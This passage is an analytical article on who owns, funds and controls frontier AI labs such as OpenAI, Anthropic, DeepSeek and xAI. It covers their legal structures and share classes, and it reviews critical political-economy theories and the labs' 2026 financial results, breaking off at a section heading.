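# Political-economy critiques of frontier AI labs and their governance structures

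## Who owns, funds and directs a frontier AI lab

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their time. In late 2026 the group includes OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; Elon Musk's xAI; and DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, China. OpenAI started as a charity, Anthropic has a public purpose in its charter, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and the researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta work inside two of the world's largest advertising businesses.

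Frontier AI labs all spend on a scale that only big investors or a very profitable parent company can support. This interests critical political economists, who study how ownership, investment and power shape production and who treat those arrangements as open to challenge. They ask who can tell a lab to stop and who gains if it doesn't, as do journalists and lawyers. Stokel-Walker (2026) asked this about Anthropic and OpenAI in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, in the week Anthropic's shares began trading, with the events of November 2023 at OpenAI in mind. OpenAI's board had used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, after staff and investors objected, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. Neither the staff nor the investors had a vote. A lab's legal structure therefore only partly explains who controls it, but the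 other influences are hard to identify without understanding that structure first.

### Profits, votes and contracts

The word "ownership" covers several rights that a company can grant separately. Profit rights entitle the holder to a share of whatever the company pays out, and of the price if the whole company is sold; people usually call this equity. Voting rights let the holder elect directors and approve or block large changes such as a merger. Contract rights are whatever the company has promised a particular party, such as a minimum purchase from that party or a licence to sell the company's products, and the party may own no shares.

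Suppose a small company, Heron, trains translation models and has 100 shares. Its founder, Ada, holds 10 shares with 20 votes each, and a pension fund holds the other 90, with one vote each. If Heron pays out $10 million in profit, the fund receives $9 million and Ada $1 million. But Ada casts 200 of the 290 votes for directors, about 69%, and so picks the whole board. Basalt, a cloud company, owns no shares in Heron, but Heron has agreed to rent Basalt's computers for $30 million a year for five years, whether or not it uses them.

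Suppose Ada decides that the next model is unsafe and wants to stop for a year. The fund would rather she carried on, but it cannot outvote her. Basalt has no vote either, but it still bills Heron. Without a new model to sell, Heron may be unable to pay, so Ada may lack the money to stop even though she has the right to. Basalt therefore has control without ownership, meaning power over a company that comes from contracts, supplies or licences rather than voting shares.

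Voting power at a frontier lab can differ widely from ownership. At Meta, the founder's share of the votes is more than four times his share of the company, according to Gioino's *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (2026). Anthropic divides voting and profit rights between classes of shares. Under the terms in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for its share sale, the founders' special share has just over half of the general vote and no claim on profits, while a different class has a full claim on profits and almost no vote. That second class goes mainly to "strategic business partners", including Amazon and Google, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Amazon and Google also rent computers to Anthropic, so they are both shareholders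 and suppliers.

### Who picks the directors, and who can sue them

A board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act carefully and loyally for someone else's benefit. Legal forms differ in whom the directors must serve, who chooses them, and who can sue if they breach their duty. The question of who can sue gets the least attention and probably deserves more, since a duty that nobody can enforce depends on the directors' goodwill. The rest of this section describes American law because the unusual forms are American.

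A charitable nonprofit may earn a surplus and pay salaries, but it may not distribute profit to insiders. Its sitting directors usually choose new ones, and all of them owe their duty to the organisation and its charitable purpose. Because it has no shareholders to enforce these rules, the state attorney general enforces them; donors and members of the public can seldom sue. An attorney general who gets involved has real leverage. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, California's attorney general obtained a memorandum under which, according to Stokel-Walker, the nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the business, and a safety committee inside the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge whether anyone uses such powers well, because the law requires these organisations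 to publish so little.

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), directors have traditionally had a duty to maximise stockholder value. Shareholders can sue them, either for themselves or on the company's behalf. Because courts give directors wide discretion, a board faces little legal risk if it pays for safety testing to protect the firm's reputation, but more if it gives up profit solely to benefit outsiders.

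A startup's more pressing concern is who its shareholders are. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe the standard arrangement, in which venture capital firms invest in exchange for board seats and preferred shares that pay out ahead of the founders' and employees' common stock. Together, these firms often end up with most of the votes. At the software startup NetScaler, one of their examples, a single venture firm came to own 60% of the company and the founder 3%. Founders of a lab whose mission might cost investors money have reason to avoid this arrangement, and Fan and Nguyen attribute the unusual structures at OpenAI and Anthropic to concerns about AI safety. But they are not persuaded that these structures work, finding them full of conflicts of interest, and they propose a legal requirement that every AI startup have a safety committee on its board.

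OpenAI first worked around the problem with a capped-profit company, a structure that no statute defines. From 2019 to 2025, private agreements capped investors' returns and made anything above the cap due to the nonprofit. The nonprofit controlled the business, so its board, which chose its own members, had final authority and owed its duty to the charitable mission. Investors could sue over promises in their contracts but had no say in choosing the board, and the attorney general kept the usual authority over the nonprofit.

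A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now use this form. Shareholders elect the directors unless the charter lets someone else fill seats. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. Anthropic's charter defines that benefit as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

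This duty is less demanding than it sounds because few people can enforce it. The people who stand to benefit cannot, because directors owe them no duty. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if, alone or together, they own at least 2% of the company's shares. For a company on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so 2% came to about $19 billion. Anthropic completed its listing on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), and at that price roughly 24,100 shares are enough. Going public exposes a lab to market pressure, but it also made many more Anthropic shareholders eligible to sue. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders need the full 2%, which was worth about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation.

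A plaintiff who can sue may still find it hard to win. A director satisfies the balancing duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company is not by itself a conflict of interest. Without a conflict, a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty under the Delaware Code unless the charter provides otherwise, which makes it hard to win damages from directors personally. The board must report on the public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders, and it sets its own standards for measuring success. These rules protect a board that gives up revenue to delay a risky model, but they equally protect a board that chooses the revenue, so the PBC form permits restraint but does little to compel it.

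A purpose trust can supply some of what the PBC lacks. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, who can sue them. A purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries, so its founding document must usually specify who may enforce it. It affects a company only through the shares it holds. The best-known example among the labs is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), writing as Anthropic's outside counsel, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they appoint and remove four of its seven directors. They owe their duty to the trust's purpose, but the directors they choose owe the same balancing duty as any other PBC director.

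Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust also has no standing veto over products. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it did not expect trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected them to focus on long-term questions, such as whether the company's leaders have reason to test for catastrophic risks instead of racing to market.

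A company with several classes of shares keeps an ordinary corporation's duties and its shareholders' right to sue, but gives some classes more votes per share than others. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and now the parent of xAI, has this structure. Under the terms in SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Class B share has ten votes to a Class A share's one, and Class B holders elect most of the board. Based on the share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), Class B makes up 39% of the shares and holds 87% of the votes. Outside shareholders can sue the directors for a breach of duty but cannot replace them.

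Large investors have fought multiple share classes for years, without much success. Of the American companies that went public in 2025, 41% had more than one class of shares, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Lichtenberg takes these figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, whose data also provide the best argument against the investors' position. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This may only be because founders can insist on extra votes when investors badly want to buy. In any case, share returns are a poor guide to whether a founder with a secure majority of votes will hold back a dangerous model. That majority makes it easier for the founder to do so, but also just as easy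 to ignore everyone who asks for it.

### Why the money comes first

Most software companies can sell an early version to a few customers and use the revenue to grow. A frontier lab must first secure compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run a model. It then pays researchers, trains the model for weeks or months and tests it before it has anything to sell. If a rival has released something better in the meantime, the lab loses much of what it spent.

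Donations did not cover the cost of frontier AI development even when that cost was small. OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, but the nonprofit had received $133 million by 2021. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, when DeepMind's total expenses were $442 million.

Even a lab with customers must reserve chips and data centres well before it knows what its next model will earn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, compared with the $141 billion it had raised. According to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese digest of reporting by The Information, DeepSeek doubled the target of its second funding round while the round was under way, partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising and partly to protect itself against an AI bubble.

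Investors who supply such sums can ask for something in return, and founders have worked hard to avoid giving them votes. By one estimate in a company filing, Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling shares before Zuckerberg lost his voting majority. It has since created a new class of stock that raises money without diluting his voting power, as Gerut reported in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (2026).

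### Six labs in December 2026

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has kept control of the company while taking outside investment. In the second funding round, 31 outside investors joined a partnership that holds DeepSeek shares, and a company 99% owned by Liang makes the partnership's decisions. The investors share in the gains, but Liang keeps the votes and holds about 67% of DeepSeek directly and indirectly, according to registry data in IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). State-backed investors supplied about 27% of the second round, up from 2% of the first.

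In the table, the deciding vote means the power to choose most of the board. Anthropic fits this definition least well because the trustees choose the majority, but the founders control nearly every other shareholder vote, and Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. The entry for xAI may change, since SpaceX is considering merging with Tesla. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the talks, Parekh (2026) estimates that Musk's share of the votes could fall from 84% to about 74% in the merged company, still leaving him in control.

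| Lab | Legal form | Main funder | Holder of the deciding vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC under a charity, the OpenAI Foundation | Microsoft, SoftBank and other private investors | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes all directors |
| Anthropic | PBC with a purpose trust and several classes of shares; on Nasdaq since November 2026 | Private investors, including Amazon and Google, and now public shareholders | Trustees for the board majority; the seven co-founders, with 50.1%, for most other matters |
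| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company with several classes of shares | Alphabet's revenue, mostly from advertising | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through ten-vote shares |
| Meta | Listed company with several classes of shares | Its own revenue, mostly from advertising | Mark Zuckerberg, with 61% of votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company with two classes of shares | SpaceX's revenue and its shareholders | Elon Musk, with about 84% of votes |
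| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company; second-round investors hold their stakes through a partnership | Liang and his hedge fund at first; since June 2026 also Tencent, the battery maker CATL and state-backed investors | Liang Wenfeng, with about 67% |

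## How critical political economists analyse a frontier model

A frontier lab must pay for a model long before the model earns anything, no matter who holds the deciding vote at the lab. Critical political economists start from that expense. They treat the model as a capital project, a large investment made in the expectation of a return, and ask where the return could come from and who will get it. Their answers differ a good deal and sometimes contradict each other.

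### A machine made of past work

Marxists start from the premise, which most economists reject, that only human labour creates new value. A machine gradually passes on its own cost to the things people make with it but adds no new value. Profit comes out of surplus value, the value workers add beyond their wages.

Critical political economists treat a trained model as a machine. Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, classifies it as fixed capital, the part of an investment that lasts through many rounds of production. A loom is fixed capital, unlike the cotton woven on it, which is used up and counts as circulating capital. A lab pays once to train a model and then uses it to answer millions of requests, so it recovers that money only if customers pay enough over the model's working life.

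Timcke is less clear about what a model costs to run. He writes that one more answer costs almost nothing, but also that OpenAI loses money on individual requests and that answering them is one of the expenses consuming the labs' growing revenue. These claims are hard to reconcile. If running costs are close to zero, a lab mainly needs more customers, but if they are high, more customers at the same price can deepen the loss.

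In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) argues that inventors mostly design machines by copying the way people have already divided up a job. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony split the calculation of logarithmic tables into simple steps for human calculators, and in the 19th century Charles Babbage tried to build the same steps into a mechanical computer. Pasquinelli thinks a large AI model repeats this for a vast number of jobs at once. Training picks out patterns from what translators have written, for example, so nobody has to study their work and design a machine for it. He calls this the "automation of automation".

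Pasquinelli concludes that AI tends towards monopoly because its builders try to capture all of society's knowledge. That alone doesn't support the conclusion, since text is easy to copy and several labs have trained on much the same public writing. A monopoly needs something that rivals cannot get, such as private data or enough chips.

*Inhuman Power* (2019), by Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, examined the relation between Marxist theory and AI before ChatGPT existed. In an interview that year, DigiLabour's *Dyer-Witheford*, Nick Dyer-Witheford explained the book's idea that AI might become a "general condition of production", meaning infrastructure that every business comes to need, like railways and electric power. Such infrastructure isn't free, and he pointed out that railway tycoons made millions from it. He expected Google, Amazon, Microsoft and a few others to sell AI through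 the cloud as something other businesses could not do without. That forecast has held up well, but his view that general, human-level AI was still largely science fiction has held up less well.

One of his co-authors, Steinhoff, interviewed workers and managers at AI companies of all sizes for *Automation and Autonomy* (2021). He found that employers remained firmly in control, although some theorists had hoped that skilled digital workers would gain independence from them. He argued that the workers' apparent growing independence was really the growing automation of their own labour. The OpenAI staff who helped bring back Sam Altman in November 2023 had more influence than this suggests, but they wanted the same outcome as the investors, so the episode doesn't show what staff can achieve against investors.

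### Why Marxists expect the rate of profit to fall

Marx's formula for the rate of profit is

p = s / (c + v)

where s is surplus value, c is constant capital (machinery, energy and materials) and v is variable capital (wages). Marxists call the ratio of c to v the organic composition of capital. If only labour creates new value, then firms that spend more on machines and less on workers shrink the source of profit relative to the money they have invested.

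Suppose every firm in an economy sells translations. At first, each dollar of wages yields a dollar of surplus value. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | c | v | s | Rate of profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People do much of the work | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Models replace many translators | 170 | 30 | 30 | 15% |
| The remaining translators also yield twice as much surplus per dollar of wages | 170 | 30 | 60 | 30% |
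| Machines also fall to half their price | 85 | 30 | 60 | 52% |

Firms buy the machines even though the average rate of profit drops to 15%, because the first to buy them capture a larger share of surplus value at the expense of the rest. The system as a whole ends up with less living labour per dollar of capital. Alexander retells this part of Marx's argument in *The AI arms race* and adds that governments are in the same race. Two days after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, urged President Trump to outspend China on AI. Alexander criticises Pasquinelli for neglecting competition and the state. The criticism is partly fair, because Pasquinelli's theory helps to explain why anyone can build a general model, but not why the labs are in such a hurry.

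Timcke presents frontier labs as an extreme case. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost about $5 million and training GPT-4 in 2023 about $100 million, and projections for later models run from $500 million to $1 billion. Researchers are also expensive, but Timcke considers their pay marginal beside infrastructure spending. He says these figures are consistent with the theory but don't prove it, partly because the leading labs had published no audited accounts when he wrote.

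The last two lines of the table show why the theory is hard to test. Marx listed forces that work against a falling rate of profit, including harder work and cheaper machinery, and with enough of both, the rate in the example ends up higher than it began. Timcke replies that labs spend any savings on training bigger models instead of keeping them as profit. That may be true, but it is a claim about how labs behave and doesn't follow from the formula. Pasquinelli reads the same formula as a cycle in which AI replaces workers, new jobs appear and profits recover, until AI has saturated the market and profits fall again. Because the formula is compatible with a fall, a recovery and a cycle, it is of little use for predicting what will happen next.

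Another objection is mathematical. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that if real wages stay the same, a technique that firms adopt because it cuts their costs cannot lower the general rate of profit. Some Marxists, including Andrew Kliman, reject the proof's assumptions. Timcke cites Kliman and Esteban Maito's study of 14 countries, which found that profit rates have trended downwards since the 19th century, with partial recoveries. But a long decline could have many causes, and an average across whole economies is weak evidence of whether OpenAI will make money.

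### Too much capital and too few uses for it

Overaccumulation, the Marxist term for capital that has grown faster than the profitable uses for it, gives a more direct explanation of the AI boom. Timcke's premise is that older industries in the rich economies no longer offer good enough returns, so investors look for a project that can absorb a lot of money now and promises large returns later. The result is what Marx called fictitious capital, meaning shares, bonds and other claims on income that nobody has earned yet. Timcke expects the labs and their suppliers to build more computing capacity and more models than customers will pay for. The excess could end in bankruptcies and write-downs, in mergers that leave a few monopolies, or in some new source of revenue.

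Timcke fits this into a longer history taken from the sociologist Giovanni Arrighi, who argued that leading powers turn from production to finance as they decline. Arrighi found the pattern in Dutch, British and American history. Timcke's evidence about the labs is much more relevant to the boom than to American decline.

Large real gains in capability are a problem for anyone who thinks the boom is purely speculative. Timcke doesn't go that far, and he grants that the technology is impressive. But he took GPT-5's cool reception in August 2025 and the limited supply of human writing to train on as signs that progress might be nearing a limit. Models have improved greatly since then. Pasquinelli made a related argument about "model collapse", the loss of quality when developers train models on other models' text, but model collapse hasn't stopped frontier models from improving.

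Useful technology can still attract too much investment. As Timcke notes, many internet companies failed in the dot-com crash even though they were right about the importance of the internet. In one passage, he reports that investors value Anthropic at $61 billion on annual revenue of $5 billion; in another, from mid-2026, at $965 billion on $47 billion. Revenue rose about ninefold, which is hard to explain if customers see little use in the product. But the valuation, a claim on future income, rose about sixteenfold, from 12 times revenue to more than 20. Whether that amounts to a bubble also depends on the labs' costs.

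### Rent and intellectual monopoly

A company can prosper in a stagnant economy if it controls something others need. Rent is the income from that control, beyond what the thing costs to supply. Rikap (2023), in *Capitalism as Usual?*, applies the idea to knowledge, using the economist Ugo Pagano's term "intellectual monopoly". The term describes a firm whose power rests on lasting control of knowledge and data, including knowledge that others helped to produce.

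Any number of people can use the same knowledge at once, so a firm that wants to charge for it must keep others out. Rikap traces the legal means to the 1980s, when the United States extended intellectual property protection to software, and to an international agreement of the mid-1990s that IBM, Pfizer and Microsoft originally drafted. Technology adds another barrier, because a firm with more data can build better algorithms, which attract more customers and so more data. Companies that rent software through the cloud cannot see its code, and their use of it supplies data that improves it. The inventor's formerly temporary lead becomes permanent, and the firms that depend on the monopolist remain independent only in a legal sense.

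Rikap's main evidence comes from Microsoft. Between 2012 and 2021, its staff published 15,170 scientific papers, 88% of them with co-authors from a total of 4,516 other organisations. Over the same period, Microsoft shared ownership of only about 1% of its 35,233 patents. Rikap concludes that Microsoft turned jointly produced knowledge into private property. However, these figures don't link any particular patent to a joint paper. Many of the papers may have had no commercial use, and Microsoft may have developed many of the patented inventions alone.

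The transformer, the design behind most language models, is a large exception to the tight control of knowledge that Rikap suggests. Google researchers invented it and published it in 2017, and OpenAI and others built competing products on it. If Google had controlled it that tightly, competitors would have taken much longer to appear.

Falling prices and numerous rivals are an even bigger problem. A firm can collect rent only while its customers lack alternatives, yet the price of a given level of capability has dropped steeply and at least half a dozen labs compete near the frontier. Timcke argues that a lab struggles to charge enough because competitors undercut it, large customers negotiate discounts, companies that build applications on its model keep part of the income, and free open models limit what anyone will pay. His theory that model prices are too low to cover costs conflicts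 with another critical theory, that they include a monopolist's premium. For the models themselves, Timcke's account seems closer to the facts so far.

Rikap's defenders could reply that the rent goes to the labs' suppliers, and Alexander's figures support this. Nvidia has an estimated 90% of the market for machine learning chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make them. But that would mean the frontier labs mostly pay the rent rather than collect it.

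Rikap and Pasquinelli also disagree about how a model's value changes over time. Rikap writes that machine learning algorithms gain value with use because they go on learning. Pasquinelli observes that newer models replace old ones within a few years. Pasquinelli is closer to right about language models, because a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, however many people use it. The developer's data and experience gain value instead, but only if the developer can pay to train the next model.

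### The dispute over technofeudalism

Some writers think income of this kind should no longer be called capitalist. In *Technoféodalisme* (2020), the French economist Cédric Durand argued that the largest digital companies profit less from investment and innovation than from monopolies and politically protected rents, which resemble the dues feudal lords took from peasants. The critic Evgeny Morozov replied that capitalism has always relied partly on force, privilege and cheap resources, so there is no reason to call the digital economy feudal.

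Rikap sides with neither. She says this is "certainly not" capitalism as usual, because firms have never before held so much power over other firms through knowledge. But employers still exploit workers, and the monopolist must keep spending on research and infrastructure or lose its position, whereas a feudal lord could live on dues without improving the land. The labs' enormous spending on new models fits Rikap's and Morozov's accounts better than Durand's. Still, Durand and Rikap disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, and they have written together on intellectual monopoly.

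One part of Rikap's argument is out of date. She thought that intellectual monopolies slowed growth partly by hoarding money, and noted that Microsoft's cash and short-term investments equalled 95% of its annual revenue in 2020 and 78% in 2021. Cloud companies have since spent heavily. Amazon alone planned to invest about $100 billion in 2025, according to Alexander. Critics now complain more often about too much investment than too little.

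### An industry built around three clouds

Scholars who study the industry's structure make fewer claims about capitalism as a whole and ask which companies supply what AI developers cannot do without. *The great Transformer* (Luitse and Denkena, 2021) begins with the transformer, a model design that Google published. Earlier language models processed text in sequence, whereas a transformer lets many chips work on it in parallel. Developers could now improve models by adding chips and data, so they began competing to build larger ones. OpenAI then sold access to GPT-3 over the internet and licensed it exclusively to Microsoft. Luitse and Denkena saw the field dividing between those with large-scale computing power and those who depended on them. The AI Index, an annual Stanford University survey that Timcke cites, supports their view: companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024,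 up from 60% in 2023.

In *Big AI*, van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2024) extended the analysis beyond models. The title refers to AI's dependence on the infrastructure, resources and investments of the largest technology companies, above all Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which had roughly 32%, 22% and 11% of the cloud market in 2023. The researchers studied the three companies' partnerships, acquisitions and investments, then every product on their cloud platforms. They found that all three companies sell infrastructure, models and applications together, and run marketplaces where other developers sell products built on their platforms. A small AI company may therefore rent computers from the same firm that invests in it, sells its product and offers a competing one.

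Company documents are good evidence of what the cloud companies offer, but weaker evidence of how hard it is for a customer to leave or whether a supplier has ever changed a lab's decision about a model. A large lab can rent from several clouds, as Anthropic does from Amazon and Google, and a cloud company that has built data centres for one big customer needs that customer too. The contracts and investments between particular labs and suppliers show which side depends more on the other.

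DeepSeek is harder for the theory to explain. According to Alexander, R1 matched or beat one of OpenAI's models on several tests at a much lower cost and with far fewer advanced chips. Van der Vlist and colleagues had already warned that an openly available model still needs computers to run on. Their warning counters the claim that open models make users independent, but it doesn't explain how a lab backed by a hedge fund got so close to the frontier.

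### Technical debates as decoys

All these theories assume that it is worth arguing about what AI can do and how to control it. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, suspect that such arguments often help the companies. They use "the Project of AI" for the joint effort by financiers, technology companies and their allies to gather money, data, chips and political influence under the name of AI. Their premise, from economic sociology, is that markets have to be built. Well-connected companies build them, usually in uncertain times, and arrange them to their own advantage.

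A decoy, in their sense, is a debate that seems to hold the companies to account but leaves this network of money and power alone. They describe five:

- The ontological decoy is the argument over what AI really is. The word's vagueness is useful to anyone raising money, and after 2022 academics and charities as well as startups recast their work as being about AI.
- The inevitability decoy is the belief that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does, which makes risky investments look necessary.
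- The disruption decoy is the debate over how many jobs AI will replace. It can distract from layoffs and offshoring that companies wanted anyway.
- The safety decoy is the treatment of safety as a technical matter for the labs to solve, which presents the companies building the systems as the people best placed to prevent harm.
- The regulatory decoy is regulation that established companies help to write. Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license AI developers, and rules of that kind can keep newcomers out.

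Vertesi and colleagues recommend targeting the money instead, through higher taxes on capital gains, stricter competition law and fewer tax loopholes. They prefer the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how dominant companies treat other firms, to its AI Act, which regulates AI as a product.

The argument explains well why a company might welcome a debate about its own dangers. It doesn't show that the dangers are unreal or that technical work on them is useless, since a company can profit from true claims as well as false ones. Technical details also affect the finances. Vertesi and colleagues would have critics look past details like DeepSeek's method for training R1, yet news of that method cut Nvidia's market value by $593 billion.

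Their theory also fits almost any outcome. Supporters build the Project of AI, and critics may build it too by paying attention to it. New open models might disrupt the network, or the leading companies might absorb them. Each of these claims could be true, but together they rule out very little. It would be easier to test the narrower claim that a safety promise or regulation is weakened or dropped when it threatens a lab's funding.

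### Labs as empires

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares OpenAI and its rivals with colonial empires in four respects. In her account, the companies take resources that belong to others, such as writers' and artists' work. They rely on badly paid labour. They dominate the production of knowledge by employing or funding much of the research community. And they justify this with a civilising mission, in which a good empire must grow strong enough to beat an evil one. Hao argues that the companies' need for resources follows from OpenAI's decision to pursue general intelligence by making models ever larger, and that other kinds of AI would need much less.

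Other authors supply evidence for parts of the comparison. Timcke reports that Kenyan workers earn one to two dollars an hour for labelling data. These wages matter morally but explain less about the labs' finances. Timcke finds that they are small next to spending on computers, so a lab could pay these workers several times as much without much effect on its budget. Luitse and Denkena recall that Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after critical research on large language models; Google described her departure as a resignation.

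Colonial empires ruled by force over people who could not leave. Hao acknowledges that AI companies have not used comparable violence, and most of their customers can switch to a competitor. Her comparison of AI companies to empires works best for people who never chose to deal with a lab, such as authors whose books it copied or residents near a data centre. It is less useful for predicting what each competing lab will release.

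### What each theory predicts

Almost all of these writers would expect labs to build large, general, closed models and sell them to businesses. An economist with no sympathy for their theories would expect the same, so finding such models doesn't confirm any one theory in particular. Evidence is more telling when it concerns something a theory rules out. These writers seldom say what would change their minds, so the last column is an inference from their arguments.

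| Theory | What labs should build and sell | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overaccumulation (Timcke) | Ever larger models while investors pay; then a search for revenue in business software, advertising or defence, followed by mergers or write-downs | Several competing labs earn lasting profits after paying for training |
| Intellectual monopoly (Rikap) | Closed models sold as a service, with small firms doing research that large ones control | Rivals keep catching up, and neither labs nor their suppliers can hold prices above cost for long |
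| Big AI (van der Vlist and colleagues) | Models designed for and sold through the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds | A lab stays at the frontier without those companies' money or computers |
| The Project of AI (Vertesi and colleagues) | Whatever attracts further investment, with safety and regulation shaped to fit | A lab gives up substantial funding or revenue to keep a commitment |
| Empire (Hao) | Large general models that use other people's work, even where smaller ones would serve | A leading lab accepts slower growth in order to use less data, labour or energy, or to pay properly for them |

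Vertesi and colleagues come closest to a direct answer on legal structure. They argue that chief executives lose most of their freedom once they need large investors, because directors and finance chiefs steer the company towards returns. They acknowledge that special shares have helped some founders keep more control, but say these founders still depend on financial markets for legitimacy, staff and the means to build products. If they are right, a charity's board, a purpose trust and a founder with ten votes a share should all make similar decisions when money is at stake.

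## OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts: what the investment has to earn

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders learn its figures from journalists who have seen its reports to investors or talked to people who have. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic came close to breaking even, while OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in.

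### The third quarter of 2026

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Known costs left out of the adjusted result | $3.0 billion in staff shares and donation charges | $2.6 billion in staff shares |
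| Origin of the figures | Unaudited accounts filed with the US securities regulator | Press reports of what OpenAI told investors |

An operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, before interest and tax. An adjusted result also leaves out costs the company treats as special, mainly the shares it gives its staff. With those shares included, OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion, according to the figures in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. The cash OpenAI spent could be higher or lower than this loss. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) derives the adjusted loss in dollars from the margins in the Journal, and the arithmetic is correct for both quarters. A loss of 109% on $10 billion of revenue is $10.9 billion, and 150% of the second quarter's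 $6.7 billion of revenue is about $10.1 billion.

The revenue figures are not quite comparable. When a cloud company sells Claude to its own customers, Anthropic counts the whole sale, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some partners' sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). The real gap between the companies is therefore probably smaller than $7 billion. Annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, is even less reliable. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figure dropped by $20 billion within a month, to about $50 billion.

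Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. In 2025 it had lost more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, so its loss shrank as its revenue grew. OpenAI's adjusted loss rose by $800 million between the second and third quarters but shrank relative to revenue.

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion. Of this, $94.3 billion came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. If a $1 billion note converts into shares that are now worth $3 billion, the company must record a $2 billion loss, although it pays out no cash. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable for this reason, and notes that in October it still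 had $131 billion, most of what it had raised.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third, partly because of a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The more worrying cause, which Nolan describes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), was that Anthropic needed more compute than it had reserved and bought the rest at short notice. Short-term compute costs much more than compute under a long contract.

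Timcke left open whether a model is cheap or expensive to run. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing for research. That exceeds the $8.9 billion that the later filing implies for all compute in those six months, so it probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. On the filed figures, making the next model costs more than serving customers. However, an earlier projection for investors put the cost of serving customers at about half of revenue, so whether a model is cheap to run may depend on what the company counts as serving.

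### About $900 billion in orders

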